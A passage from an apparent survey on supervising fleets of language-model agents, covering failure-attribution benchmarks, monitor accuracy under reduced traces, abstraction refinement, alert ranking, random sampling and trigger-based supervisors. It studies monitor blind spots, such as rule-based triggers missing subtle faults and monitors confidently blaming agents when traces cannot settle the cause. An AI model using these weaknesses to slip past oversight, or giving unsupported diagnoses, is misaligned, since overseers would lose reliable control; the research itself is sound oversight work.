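where S means "since". The rule is true if the tests passed at some point and their status hasn't been "failed" or "pending" since then. If the status goes from "passed" to "checking", the rule stays true while the extra check runs. If it goes on to "failed", the rule becomes false and the committer can't merge. When the test agent starts on a new version, it sets the status back to "pending", so a pass for the old version doesn't count for the new one.

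The rule contains nothing about how any agent reasons. It could also prevent the build from breaking when agent 5 renames a function that agent 9 is using, provided the supervisor defines the version under test as the combined project after both merges.

To apply such a rule, an agent must know which of its information about the others is newest, but messages don't always arrive in the order the events happened. In Bollig's system, every message carries a count of how many events the sender knows about for each agent, along with the latest values the rules need. The receiver keeps the more recent values. The amount of information grows with the number of agents times the number of parts in the rules, so with twenty agents and fifteen parts, each agent would store about 300 yes/no values, plus the counts.

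Bollig proves that each agent computes exactly the right answer given the events it could know about, and has checked the core of the proof by computer. The committer can still merge faulty code. Suppose the tests pass, the test agent then finds a failure, and its message is still on the way when the committer decides. The committer will correctly conclude, from the events it could know about, that it may merge. A complete log ordered by sending time would have shown the failure, but a central supervisor could make the same mistake because it would also have to wait for that entry to reach its log. A designer could require the committer to ask the test agent for its current status before an important merge, though this would add some delay.

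Bollig's approach also depends on a known plan, though a limited one. The programmer writes the workflow for the whole group, and the system derives each agent's part from it. The programmer has to know that the test agent will report one of four statuses, but not how it will investigate a failure. *GraphTracer* (2025) instead records which agents supplied the information that each agent's output depends on, and uses this record to trace failures. But its formal model allows only one agent to act at a time, so it leaves out the simultaneous requests that cause contention and deadlocks in a fleet like the twenty coding agents.

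All of these checks depend on what the system records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether formal rules could detect harmful sequences of actions in existing security benchmarks. A typical rule is that an agent must have approval for a particular object before doing anything irreversible to it. The study concludes that the value of such rules depends as much on what the trace contains as on what the rule language can express. If a trace records that someone gave approval but not for which object, the rule can't be checked, whatever language it is written in. Similarly, a supervisor can't check whether a coding agent merged the version it had tested if the test results don't include a version number.

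## How much does more detail help in diagnosing failures of language-model agents?

A supervisor that knows a run has failed must still find out why, often from the trace alone. Failure attribution means finding which agent caused the failure and at which step. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models acting as monitors do this when given more or less detailed traces. The monitors generally did better with more detail, but they overlooked much of the information they had, and some kinds of detail made their diagnoses worse.

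### What counts as a correct diagnosis

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 126 have up to ten steps, and each comes from a team of agents that a program assembled for one task. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, the system of five specialized agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, about 27 minutes each. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

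Their labels follow a formal rule. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i, t) be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They blame the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and they treat a mistake as recoverable while another component still has the job of catching it. Suppose agent 5 calls a function by the wrong name and agent 9, whose job is to review the change, approves it. Agent 5 is responsible under the Who&When rule, because correcting its mistake would have saved the run, but the TraceElephant rule places the failure at agent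 9's review. A monitor could understand these events fully and still be marked wrong on one of the benchmarks, so accuracy figures partly measure agreement with a benchmark's rule for assigning blame.

### Complete and reduced traces

TraceElephant has 220 failed runs: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent (which assembles a new team for each task), and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but its planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

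Chen and colleagues placed a program between each system and its language model to record every request and response. Their traces contain the input to each step as well as its output and any tool results. Each trace also has metadata on the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. Three annotators who had debugged such systems labelled the runs and settled uncertain cases by discussion. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

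The monitor in the main tests was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It also had the correct answer to each task or, for SWE-Agent, the test results. The table gives its accuracy as Chen and colleagues removed parts of the trace:

| What the monitor had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The complete trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

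When the monitor lost both, it got about 26 fewer components and 29 fewer steps right over 220 runs. It had far fewer correct steps to begin with, so its correct steps fell by 43% and its correct components by only 18%.

A monitor can often guess from the outputs which component was at fault, because each component has its own role. If a web search went badly, the component that browses the web is an obvious suspect, and the monitor doesn't have to work out which of its many steps went wrong. To identify the step, the monitor usually needs to know what information the component had when it acted. Suppose agent 9 writes a file that uses an old function name. A trace of outputs contains the file, and perhaps an earlier message announcing the new name, but it doesn't show whether that message reached agent 9's context window. If it did, agent 9 made the error when it wrote the file; if it didn't,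 the error happened earlier, when the message wasn't passed on. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

Removing either the metadata or the inputs hurt the choice of component almost as much as removing both. The metadata and inputs probably overlap, since an agent's instructions can appear in both.

Chen and colleagues also let the monitor test its diagnoses by running the system again. The monitor named up to three suspect steps, and a program replayed the run up to each one, changed the request so that the agent would avoid the suspected mistake, and let the system continue for three more steps. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the faulty step and from 65.9% to 66.7% for the faulty component, or about seven more correct steps and two more correct components. Some of this small gain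 could be due to chance. The replays stopped after three steps because many failures came from the system's overall design, so even a correct fix might not have saved the run. The test can therefore confirm that something went wrong at a step, but not that the mistake caused the failure.

### One trace, four ways of reading it

A monitor's accuracy depends on how it reads a trace as well as on what the trace contains. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same complete traces in four ways:

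| How the monitor read the trace | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| It saw every step's output and opened the full record of any step it chose | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| It read everything at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| It read one step at a time and stopped at the first it blamed | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| It repeatedly chose which half of the remaining steps held the error | 38.9% | 12.9% |

The best and worst methods differ by 17 percentage points in how often they name the correct step, which is more than the 13 points lost by removing the inputs and metadata from the trace. A monitor that searched a trace without inputs or metadata still named the correct step more often (17% of the time) than one that read the complete trace by halves.

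Errors accumulate in the two weaker methods. Repeatedly halving a 30-step trace to find the error takes about five choices, and if each is right two times in three, all five are right only 13% of the time. A monitor that reads step by step and wrongly stops at 5% of sound steps has a 38% chance of reaching an error at step 20.

In earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, also with GPT-4o, reading step by step was the best way to find the step with the error in short logs. It was right 25.5% of the time when the monitor knew the correct answer to the task. Reading everything at once was right 12.5% of the time, worse than the 19% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ranking changed in their tests because their traces were longer, so a monitor reading step by step built up too much context. Exact scores also don't count near misses, which were more common when the monitor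 read everything at once. In the long logs of Who&When, this method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for reading step by step. A person who will inspect that part of the trace anyway may prefer it.

Newer models are much better at finding failures in these logs. With these methods, GPT-4o identified the faulty step in at most 8.8% of the long Who&When logs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five models from 2026, which scored between 25% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 39% (Opus 4.8). These scores are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, where a single log changes the score by 3.6 points, and the models may have been trained on this public benchmark. But the logs still contained only outputs, so those outputs probably included much of the evidence that GPT-4o missed.

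But a better model can't recover what a trace leaves out. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Peng (2026) gave 218 of the TraceElephant runs to five models from 2026. When they replaced the content of every step with a placeholder, no model named any component or step correctly. With the content restored, the models named the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs. That is below GPT-4o's 28% in the original study, perhaps because Zhu and Peng cut the middle out of any request longer than 3,000 characters.

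### When extra detail misleads

For their main experiment, Zhu and Peng generated artificial runs to control exactly what each monitor saw. In every run, a chain of nine components had to update one record in a database. In the faulty runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looked wrong until several steps later, when the system followed the reference, updated that record and failed a final check. The monitors had to find the step where the component chose that reference.

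Five models each diagnosed 144 such faults from different views of the same runs:

| What the monitor saw | Right step, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3% to 100% |
| Everything except which reference each component chose | 0% |
| Everything except the list of what each reference points to | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| Everything except tool inputs and changes of state | 81.2% to 100% |
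| Only who acted, the references chosen, the list, and the final check | 86.1% to 100% |

With some views, the monitors could tell that a run had failed but almost never found the cause. Similarly, the helicopter monitor could raise a correct alarm but give the wrong explanation.

The last two rows are surprising. Removing the tool inputs and changes of state left four of the five models at least as accurate as before. Qwen 3.7 Max, the least accurate model on complete traces, improved from 40.3% to at least 86.1% when given only the four kinds of information in the last row. Zhu and Peng suggest that more detail about later events can lead a monitor to focus on an error's consequences instead of its source.

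The zero in the second row is less informative because Zhu and Peng built the runs in pairs that differ only in where the bad choice occurred, so the two runs in a pair are identical once the choices are removed. Different information would also be useful for other faults. For a deadlock, for example, a supervisor needs the kind of state information that these monitors did better without.

Zhu and Peng then tested whether monitors recognise when a trace can't settle the question. They gave the monitors pairs of runs that looked identical but had different causes, and told them to decline to answer if the evidence was insufficient. When the traces were sparse, no model named a cause. When they were rich but still ambiguous, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in 100%. So a detailed trace that lacks the crucial fact can be more dangerous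 than a sparse one, because the monitor is more likely to blame an agent that wasn't at fault. Asking the monitors to rule out other explanations first reduced these unsupported answers for three models, to zero for Claude Opus 5, but not for DeepSeek or Qwen.

### Longer traces

Diagnostic accuracy falls as traces get longer, and traces grow as agents take on longer tasks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, all three ways of reading the logs had close to 0% accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure when logs ran from 93 to 130 steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of more recent methods also fell, from between 35% and 50% on short traces to below 15% on long ones. Its own method, which filters the candidate steps, stayed above 20%.

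How often the monitor finds an error also depends on where in the run it occurs. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the monitor found 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but 8% of those in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors happen early, typically when the agent in charge divides up the task badly, and they may not become visible until a later step fails. A supervisor that reads only the end of a long trace would therefore miss the steps where most of these errors occur.

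### Turning a trace into a graph

One response to long traces is to organise them before diagnosis. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, do this with a method called CHIEF, which has three parts:

1. **The graph.** A language model divides the run into subtasks. For each agent in a subtask, it records what the agent observed, thought, did and got back. It then links subtasks, agents and steps that depend on one another.
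2. **The criteria.** The model writes down what each subtask should have achieved. It works backwards through the subtasks, and within each one looks for agents and steps that fell short.
3. **The causal checks.** For each suspect step, it checks whether the error came from an earlier step, where the data first became wrong, and whether a later step put it right. If the agents were repeating themselves, it checks whether the planner or the agent carrying out the plan was to blame.

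Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 58 long logs of Who&When, with the correct answers available:

| What the monitor used | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The original log, read at once | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| The graph alone | 37.9% | 19.0% |
| The graph and the criteria | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| The graph and the causal checks | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| All three | 77.6% | 29.3% |

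On the long logs, the graph alone raised the number of correctly identified steps from 3 to 11 but cut the number of correctly identified agents from 29 to 22. Wang and colleagues think the graph overloaded the model with structure it had no procedure for using. On the short logs, where there was less to take in, the graph improved both scores. The complete method used about 55,000 tokens per long log, compared with 22,000 for reading the log once.

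FAMAS, an older method in the same comparison, finds the step that caused the failure by replaying the whole task many times and looking for statistical differences between runs. It identified the right step in 41.4% of the long logs, well above CHIEF's rate, but used about 432,000 tokens per log. Repeated runs may therefore help more than the small gain from replays in TraceElephant suggests, if the supervisor has enough compute and the task is safe to repeat.

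*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective structure. Its method starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces the flow of information back to every step that contributed to it. It then goes forwards through those steps, marking where an error entered, which agents passed it on and whether any agent corrected it. A separate branch looks for loops in which agents keep trying to do the same thing without progress. Each branch produces up to two candidates, and the monitor chooses the one whose correction seems most likely to have saved the run.

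Without access to the correct answers, this method identified the right step in 32.8% of the long logs and 50.0% of the short ones, compared with 29.3% and 45.6% for CHIEF under the same condition. The difference on the long logs is only two out of 58, which is weak evidence that one structure is better than the other.

Liao and colleagues' tests with one branch removed are more revealing. Without the branch for loops, the method still found 31.0% of the steps in the long logs, but its score for agents fell from 74.1% to 55.2%. Without the branch that follows errors from step to step, it found just 1.7% of the steps, because it could look only for loops and had almost no chance of finding any other kind of failure.

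Both CHIEF and the newer method were less accurate at identifying the agent responsible for a failure in some groups of longer logs. Liao and colleagues suggest that a structure may hide failure patterns that it doesn't represent. Each group had only 9 to 11 logs, so the drop could also be due to chance, but the suggestion is plausible because a graph is a coarse model of the trace. For example, a graph that records which agent used which information would leave out that agent 3 holds the merge lock while it waits for agent 8.

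### Two structured views of one agent's work

A supervisor also has to notice questionable decisions before anyone reports a failure. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for this called AgentMonBench. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software projects:

- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted conditions from a project's specification, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the specification no longer covered.
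- **Silent changes.** They made five changes to a program's behaviour that contradicted its specification but still passed the existing tests.
- **Real sessions.** The monitor read a session between a person and a coding agent, up to the point where the person objected to something, and had to pick out the decision that needed checking.

For the first two parts, Sun and colleagues compared a plain monitor, which searched the files and read blocks of code, with monitors that each used one of two structured views. RepoGraph shows which functions call or contain which others. The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG) groups code into behaviours, each with a condition, an operation and a result, and sets them beside the matching passages of the specification. Every monitor had the same limits on how much it could read.

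The table gives the results for one monitor model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on missing requirements. The scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both omissions and false findings.

| View | Identifying the missing requirement | Locating the code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.250 | 0.305 |
| RepoGraph | 0.241 | 0.270 |
| EBG | 0.326 | 0.418 |

RepoGraph's disadvantage in the first column is tiny, but at locating code, seven of the eight models tested did worse with RepoGraph than with the plain view, and all eight did better with EBG. The call graph may help an agent that has to edit the code, but the monitor had to judge whether the code did something nobody had asked for, and a list of function calls provides little evidence about that.

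EBG also needed all of its parts. When Sun and colleagues kept its behaviours but removed the groups and the links between them, Luna's score for locating code fell by 0.249 to about 0.17, well below its score with the plain view. Similarly, CHIEF's graph without its procedures was worse than the original log for identifying the agent.

### Do monitors lack the information or fail to use it?

Sun and colleagues checked whether three models using EBG had the evidence in view each time they failed as monitors. In 74% to 81% of the failures on missing requirements, the monitor had the relevant code in view and still missed or misjudged the problem. For silent changes, where they counted only failures to locate the code, the figure was 69% to 77%. In the real sessions it was 100%. These percentages come from one of the two language models that judged the answers, but the other gave similar results.

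Zheng and colleagues looked for unused information inside the monitors themselves. They gave Who&When logs to seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded the models' internal activations at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score

s(x) = w · x + b,

where x is the standardised activation and w and b are values learned from labelled logs. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

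The probes found the failing steps much more often than the models' own answers did. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best of three prompting methods found 14.3% of the failing steps in short logs and 7.1% in long ones, while the probe found 47.6% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers.

The probe had an advantage over the prompted model, though, because only the probe learned from labelled examples. It may have picked up patterns in the benchmark, such as which kinds of step the annotators tended to blame, so its success doesn't prove that the model had worked out what went wrong.

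Zheng and colleagues therefore tried to make the models use the information. They identified attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on) that tended to focus on the failing step, and other heads that strongly influenced the answer. During a new diagnosis, they took a vote among the first group to pick a step, then steered the second group towards it. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 30.2% on short logs and 10.7% on long ones. The smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 7.1% to 25.0% on long logs. The method still uses labelled logs to choose the heads, but because it changes the model's own answer, it is better evidence than the probe that the information was usable.

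The experiment covers only small models because Zheng and colleagues had no access to the activations of the closed ones. When asked directly, the best closed models already find more steps than the probes found from the small models' activations, so the closed models may leave less information unused.

Monitors therefore seem to need an agent's inputs and the content of its decisions to diagnose many failures, but once they have these, most of their remaining errors come from poor judgement. If a supervisor already records complete traces, a better monitor or a better way of reading the traces is likely to help more than recording more detail.

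### Known failures in small teams

Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, so the monitor knows from the start that something went wrong. *CatchBench* (2026) makes the same point about Who&When Pro, a much larger benchmark of 12,326 runs with inserted errors. Who&When Pro's tests begin after the failure and don't measure whether a monitor could predict a failure during a run without raising too many false alarms.

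AgentMonBench includes a small test of false alarms, in which each part has 50 cases that needed a person's attention and 50 that didn't. In the real sessions, GLM-5.3 with the plain view flagged 46% of the cases that needed attention and 36% of those that didn't. With EBG, it flagged 54% and 16%. If only 5 sessions in 100 needed attention, the monitor would raise about 2 correct alarms and 34 false ones with the plain view, and about 3 correct and 15 false with EBG. Better organisation would save the supervisor a lot of time, but most alarms would still be false and the monitor would miss nearly half of the cases that needed attention.

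The benchmarks for failure attribution also involve small teams in which exactly one agent or component acts at each step, so none of them covers twenty agents working at once. They are based on the assumption that one decisive error explains each failure, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF may not work when many small deviations together cause a failure.

Failures that arise between agents often don't fit that assumption. If agents 3 and 8 deadlock, changing either one's lock order would have prevented the failure, so the rule about the earliest decisive error assigns the error to whichever acted first. When all twenty agents resend their calls and together make 800 a minute against a quota of 600, returning any one agent to its normal 25 still leaves 785 calls a minute. No single correction turns that failure into a success, so under the Who&When definition there is no decisive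 error for a monitor to find, however detailed the trace.

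## Can a supervisor change its level of detail while the agents run?

A supervisor can use a coarse model for most of a run and add detail when that model proves inadequate, by splitting situations it had treated as the same. Engineers who check chips and programs for faults call this refinement, and they automated it long before language-model agents existed.

### Splitting merged states automatically

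Model checking has to cover every state a system could reach, so it runs into the same explosion of states as a supervisor. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) starts with a coarse model that merges real states into groups, and splits a group only when the model gives a wrong answer. Group A leads to group B if any real state in A can lead to any real state in B. Every real behaviour therefore has a counterpart in the coarse model, which also contains some behaviours that can't happen in the real system.

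The method repeats three steps:

1. Check whether the coarse model has the property that the designer wants to prove. If it does, the real system has it too, and the method stops. Otherwise the checker produces a counterexample, which is a path through the merged states that violates the property.
2. Test whether the counterexample is real. Start with the real starting states in the path's first merged state, work out which real states they can lead to in the second, and continue along the path. If some real states are left at the end, the design has a fault. If none are left at some point, no real run follows this path and the counterexample is spurious.
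3. Split the merged state where the path broke off, so that the states real runs can reach are separate from the states that lead on to the next part of the path. Then go back to step 1.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that turns from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose a designer merges green and yellow into "go" and wants to prove that the light always turns red again. Green leads to yellow, so "go" can lead to "go", and the coarse model contains a path on which the light never turns red. A real light leaves "go" after two steps, so this path is a spurious counterexample. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the path.

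There is often more than one way to make the split. In another example from Clarke and colleagues, a merged state contains states 7, 8 and 9. Real runs reach only 9, but only 7 leads on to the next merged state. The split has to separate 7 from 9, and 8 could go with either. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that adds the fewest new states is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They put states like 8 with states like 7 and accept a model that may be slightly finer than necessary.

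The method can't split merged states forever, because eventually each would contain only one real state. For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, it always ends with a proof or a real fault. Clarke and colleagues tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two leading model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, it found a fault nobody had discovered.

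A fleet's designer could use the method in this original form on the program that grants locks, before any agent starts. A coarse model with the label "waiting" would contain a path on which an agent waits forever. If agents may take the locks in any order, the test in step 2 would find a real run in which this happens, because agent 3 takes the merge lock, agent 8 takes the test database, and each then waits for the other's lock.

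### Ten minutes without a merge

Suppose the twenty coding agents are running and their supervisor tracks only how many are in each state. Ten are calling a model, three are planning, two are running tests and five are waiting. These counts are normal for a busy afternoon, but no merge has finished in the last ten minutes, when about three usually would have.

The counts fit both a queue and a deadlock, so the supervisor needs more detail to tell them apart. It first splits "waiting" by what each agent is waiting for, and finds four agents waiting for the merge lock and one for the test database. This rules out the call quota as the cause, but whoever holds the merge lock might just be slow. The supervisor splits the label again, by who holds what each agent is waiting for. This shows that agents 3 and 8 are waiting for each other, which is a cycle in the wait-for graph, so the supervisor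 restarts one of them.

Recording how long each agent had waited, or which file it was editing, would have added detail without distinguishing the queue from the deadlock. The supervisor also didn't need to know anything more about the fifteen agents that weren't waiting.

### Coarse models that stay silent

Unlike the supervisor's procedure, the original method of Clarke and colleagues uses a coarse model that covers every real behaviour, so any real fault appears in it as a counterexample. The model's only mistakes are false alarms, and each one shows where to split.

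A supervisor's model usually leaves some behaviours out. Suppose the supervisor models each agent separately and has learned that a waiting agent nearly always moves again within an hour. The model predicts that agents 3 and 8 will both move soon. Because it doesn't include deadlock as a possibility, it never raises an alarm about one, and the supervisor gets no sign that it should add detail.

The supervisor could try to copy the original method by assuming that any waiting agent might wait forever. It would then have to investigate every wait. This is practical for locks, because a program can check the lock table in a few steps, but not for everything a language-model agent might do. A model that covered all of that would predict that almost anything could happen next, and nobody has a complete description of the agents to test its alarms against.

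The signal to add detail therefore has to come from outside the supervisor's model of the agents. It can come from the fleet's overall results, alerts about individual events, or random checks.

### Measuring overall results

The number of finished merges is useful because it doesn't depend on which labels the supervisor keeps. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives a similar example from data analysis. An agent that joins two tables wrongly may pair every row of one with every row of the other, so two 1,000-row tables produce a million rows. The result is a valid table with plausible column names. A language model examining its own output wouldn't notice the mistake, but a simple rule about the number of rows catches it immediately.

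The meaning of such a signal depends on what is normal at the time. If the fleet merges only six times an hour, at random moments, 37% of ten-minute periods will contain no merge. A program can check the lock table each time, but a person would soon ignore the signal.

Each measure also reveals only the failures that affect it. When agent 5 renames a function and agent 9 uses the old name, both merges go through, so the supervisor has to check whether the combined project builds. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that interaction problems, such as lost messages, conflicting instructions and handoffs that time out, must also trigger a new check of a multi-agent system. Otherwise a monitor may detect drift in one agent's behaviour but miss drift in how the agents behave together.

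### Ranking alerts by their value

Twenty agents can easily produce more alerts than a supervisor can follow up. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, faced this problem with software that helped army officers monitor hundreds of soldiers and vehicles. They distinguish the value of information, which is how much it helps somebody make a decision, from the value of an alert, which also depends on how much it disrupts the person receiving it. An alert about something important may have little value if the officer is dealing with something more urgent, while a reminder of something the officer already knew may have a high value if they seem to have forgotten it.

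Their software estimated these values with adjustable rules:

- It ignored small deviations, such as a unit less than 30 seconds late or less than 150 metres out of position.
- It held back similar alerts about the same friendly unit for 120 seconds, and about the same hostile one for 90.
- After 12 minutes, it assumed that the officer might have forgotten an alert and stopped using it as a reason to hold back new ones.
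- It repeated a warning about an enemy only if the threat had become significantly closer or stronger.

The right level of abstraction also depended on the mission. The software could represent a squad's position by its members' average position, but if the squad was spread along a curved road, there might be nobody at that point. One member arriving may be enough for a mission to observe a valley, whereas an attack may need all of them. Wilkins and colleagues therefore gave each type of mission its own rule for deciding where a unit was.

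In a 90-minute simulation, the software received more than 45,000 events. Each commander had a different plan, so the software sent 73 alerts to the battalion commander, 36 to a company commander and 7 to a platoon leader. The developers and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts were unwanted and that the software had reported every important situation. For comparison, they cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The developers helped judge their own system on one scenario, so its true error rate may have been higher.

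For the coding agents, a ranking like this would put "no merge for ten minutes" above "agent 12 is repeating itself in the documentation". But it can rank only alerts that somebody has designed, and the military software had just 13 types of alert. Wilkins and colleagues partly dealt with this by letting users request reports on events whose consequences the software couldn't work out.

More recent methods use past runs to determine when to intervene. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes monitors whose thresholds a designer sets using a separate collection of runs, to control the probability of a false alarm. This limits how much attention the supervisor spends on false alarms, but a monitor that rarely raises them can still miss many failures.

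### Checking agents at random

Random checks can also find problems that nobody anticipated. Suppose the supervisor picks two of the twenty agents at random every ten minutes and reads their traces in full. Each agent has a 10% chance of being picked in each round. If one agent has a fault that the supervisor always recognises when it reads that agent's trace, finding the fault takes ten rounds on average, or 100 minutes.

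This works much less well for faults between agents. There are 190 pairs, so the supervisor sees a given pair together only once in 190 checks on average, or about every 32 hours. After 190 checks, there is still a 37% chance that it has never seen that pair together.

The supervisor can find some faults between agents by starting with only one of the two traces. Agent 3's trace would show that it requested the test database and never received it, which would lead the supervisor to agent 8. Of the 190 possible samples, 37 include at least one of these two agents, so the supervisor would find the deadlock after about five checks. The outdated function name is harder to find. Agent 5's trace shows a sensible rename and agent 9's shows a sensible new file, so the supervisor has no reason to look further unless it reads both.

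Larger, less frequent checks are better at finding such faults. The table shows what a supervisor gets from reading twenty traces in samples of different sizes:

| Agents in each check | Number of checks | Average times it reads a given agent | Average times it reads a given pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The amount of reading is the same in each row, but the supervisor has to hold more traces at once and waits longer between checks. It could instead sample mostly from pairs that have recently used the same file or lock. If there were 19 such pairs, each would come up every 19 checks. Some checks should still be completely random, in case two agents affect each other in a way the records don't show.

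A designer can also choose in advance which outputs to monitor. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) groups the steps of a team of agents into stages, such as retrieving facts, reasoning and answering, and models how an error in one stage carries over into the next. In one illustration, 90% of a retrieval error persists into the reasoning stage, where it also disturbs the reasoning. A monitor at the reasoning stage might therefore detect errors from both stages without being able to tell them apart. The method chooses outputs, within a fixed monitoring budget, so that the possible sources of an error can be told apart. It needs fault-free runs to learn from, and twenty agents with unrelated tasks may not follow a pattern regular enough to model.

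### SupervisorAgent

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a supervisor for language-model agents that looks closely only when something triggers it. A simple program, with no language model, examines every step that an agent completes. In their main tests, the program called the supervisor, named SupervisorAgent, in any of these cases:

- A sub-agent delivered its final report.
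- The step produced an error.
- The agent had reached a multiple of eight steps, or its last five tool calls were identical.
- The step returned more than 3,000 characters, as a long web page might.

SupervisorAgent then receives the overall task, the agent's own task, its recent actions and a summary of its latest step. If the agent seems inefficient, SupervisorAgent also receives the trace of the whole team. It can approve the step, add advice, replace what the agent saw with a corrected or shorter version, or ask another agent to verify a fact.

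On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often need web searches and other tools, a team of agents using GPT-4.1 answered 50.91% correctly with or without SupervisorAgent. SupervisorAgent reduced the average number of tokens per question by 29.68%, from about 528,000 to 371,000, counting the tokens it used itself. With supervision, the team answered two more of the hardest questions and two fewer of the medium ones, which could easily be chance.

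Most of the reduction in tokens came from shortening long observations. Without shortening, the reduction was only 15.96%. Shortening also caused nearly all of the delay. The average question took 234 seconds without SupervisorAgent and 321 seconds (37% longer) with the full system, but only 236 seconds when SupervisorAgent didn't shorten long observations.

Shortening an observation can also remove information the agent needs. With another framework, single observations exceeded 200,000 characters, and Lin and colleagues warn that SupervisorAgent might omit or invent important details when compressing them. They also found that apparent clutter, such as a web page's formatting or a sign that text had been cut off, could help agents decide what to do next. Because the agent sees the supervisor's summary instead of the original observation, a bad summary can cause errors as well as hide them.

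The SupervisorAgent case study shows how supervision can help, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents had to answer a question about a story on a dog harness company's website. Without supervision, they paged through a website, tried two more searches and gave up. In the supervised run, SupervisorAgent told an agent to stop paging and search by date, and the team found the answer. But the unsupervised agents had been searching a different brand's website, so they might not have found the answer even with better searching.

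How often the triggers fire depends on how the agents fail. Weaker models often make basic mistakes, such as malformed tool calls, which trigger SupervisorAgent frequently and reduce the savings. Lin and colleagues note that stronger models may trigger it too rarely, because their errors are subtler. This is probably a bigger problem with the models of late 2026 than with those they tested.

In *Cadence*, a 2026 paper on monitoring coding agents by Wang, Ye and colleagues, an agent overseen by a monitor that relied on fixed rules failed 152 of 300 programming tasks. In 35 of those failures, the rules never triggered any guidance. The agent had changed the wrong part of the code, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, but its sequence of actions didn't look unusual.

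Another monitor that uses little compute shows why a trigger should be compared with a random one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that takes about seven millionths of a second per trace and withholds answers that look unreliable. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, it withheld 33.5% of answers and reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced that share to about 37%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, which used few tools, the monitor hardly ever intervened.

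SupervisorAgent's triggers would also miss some failures in a large fleet, such as deadlocks, because the filter runs when an agent completes a step and deadlocked agents don't complete any. When the fleet exceeds its call quota, the triggers could instead fire too often. If 200 rejected calls a minute each counted as an error, and SupervisorAgent shared the quota, its own calls would add to the overload.

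### Finding the right place before reading closely

Once a signal has arrived, the supervisor still has to decide which part of the record to read. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that picks one record from a failed run and then diagnoses the error from that record. The first stage is a simple program that uses words and word fragments to pick the record. It learns from labelled failures by comparing the faulty record with the others in the same run. The second stage reads the chosen record and some facts about its position and the agent that wrote it, then names the type of error.

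RecordRoute correctly identified the agent, the step and the type of error in 77.47% of 6,257 failed runs from Who&When Pro, the benchmark with inserted errors. With the same choice of agent and step, accuracy fell to 69.28% when the second stage read the whole trace instead of the chosen record. The record typically contained about a fifth of the text. Like the monitors that did better with fewer kinds of information, the second stage seems to have done worse because it also read the later consequences of an error.

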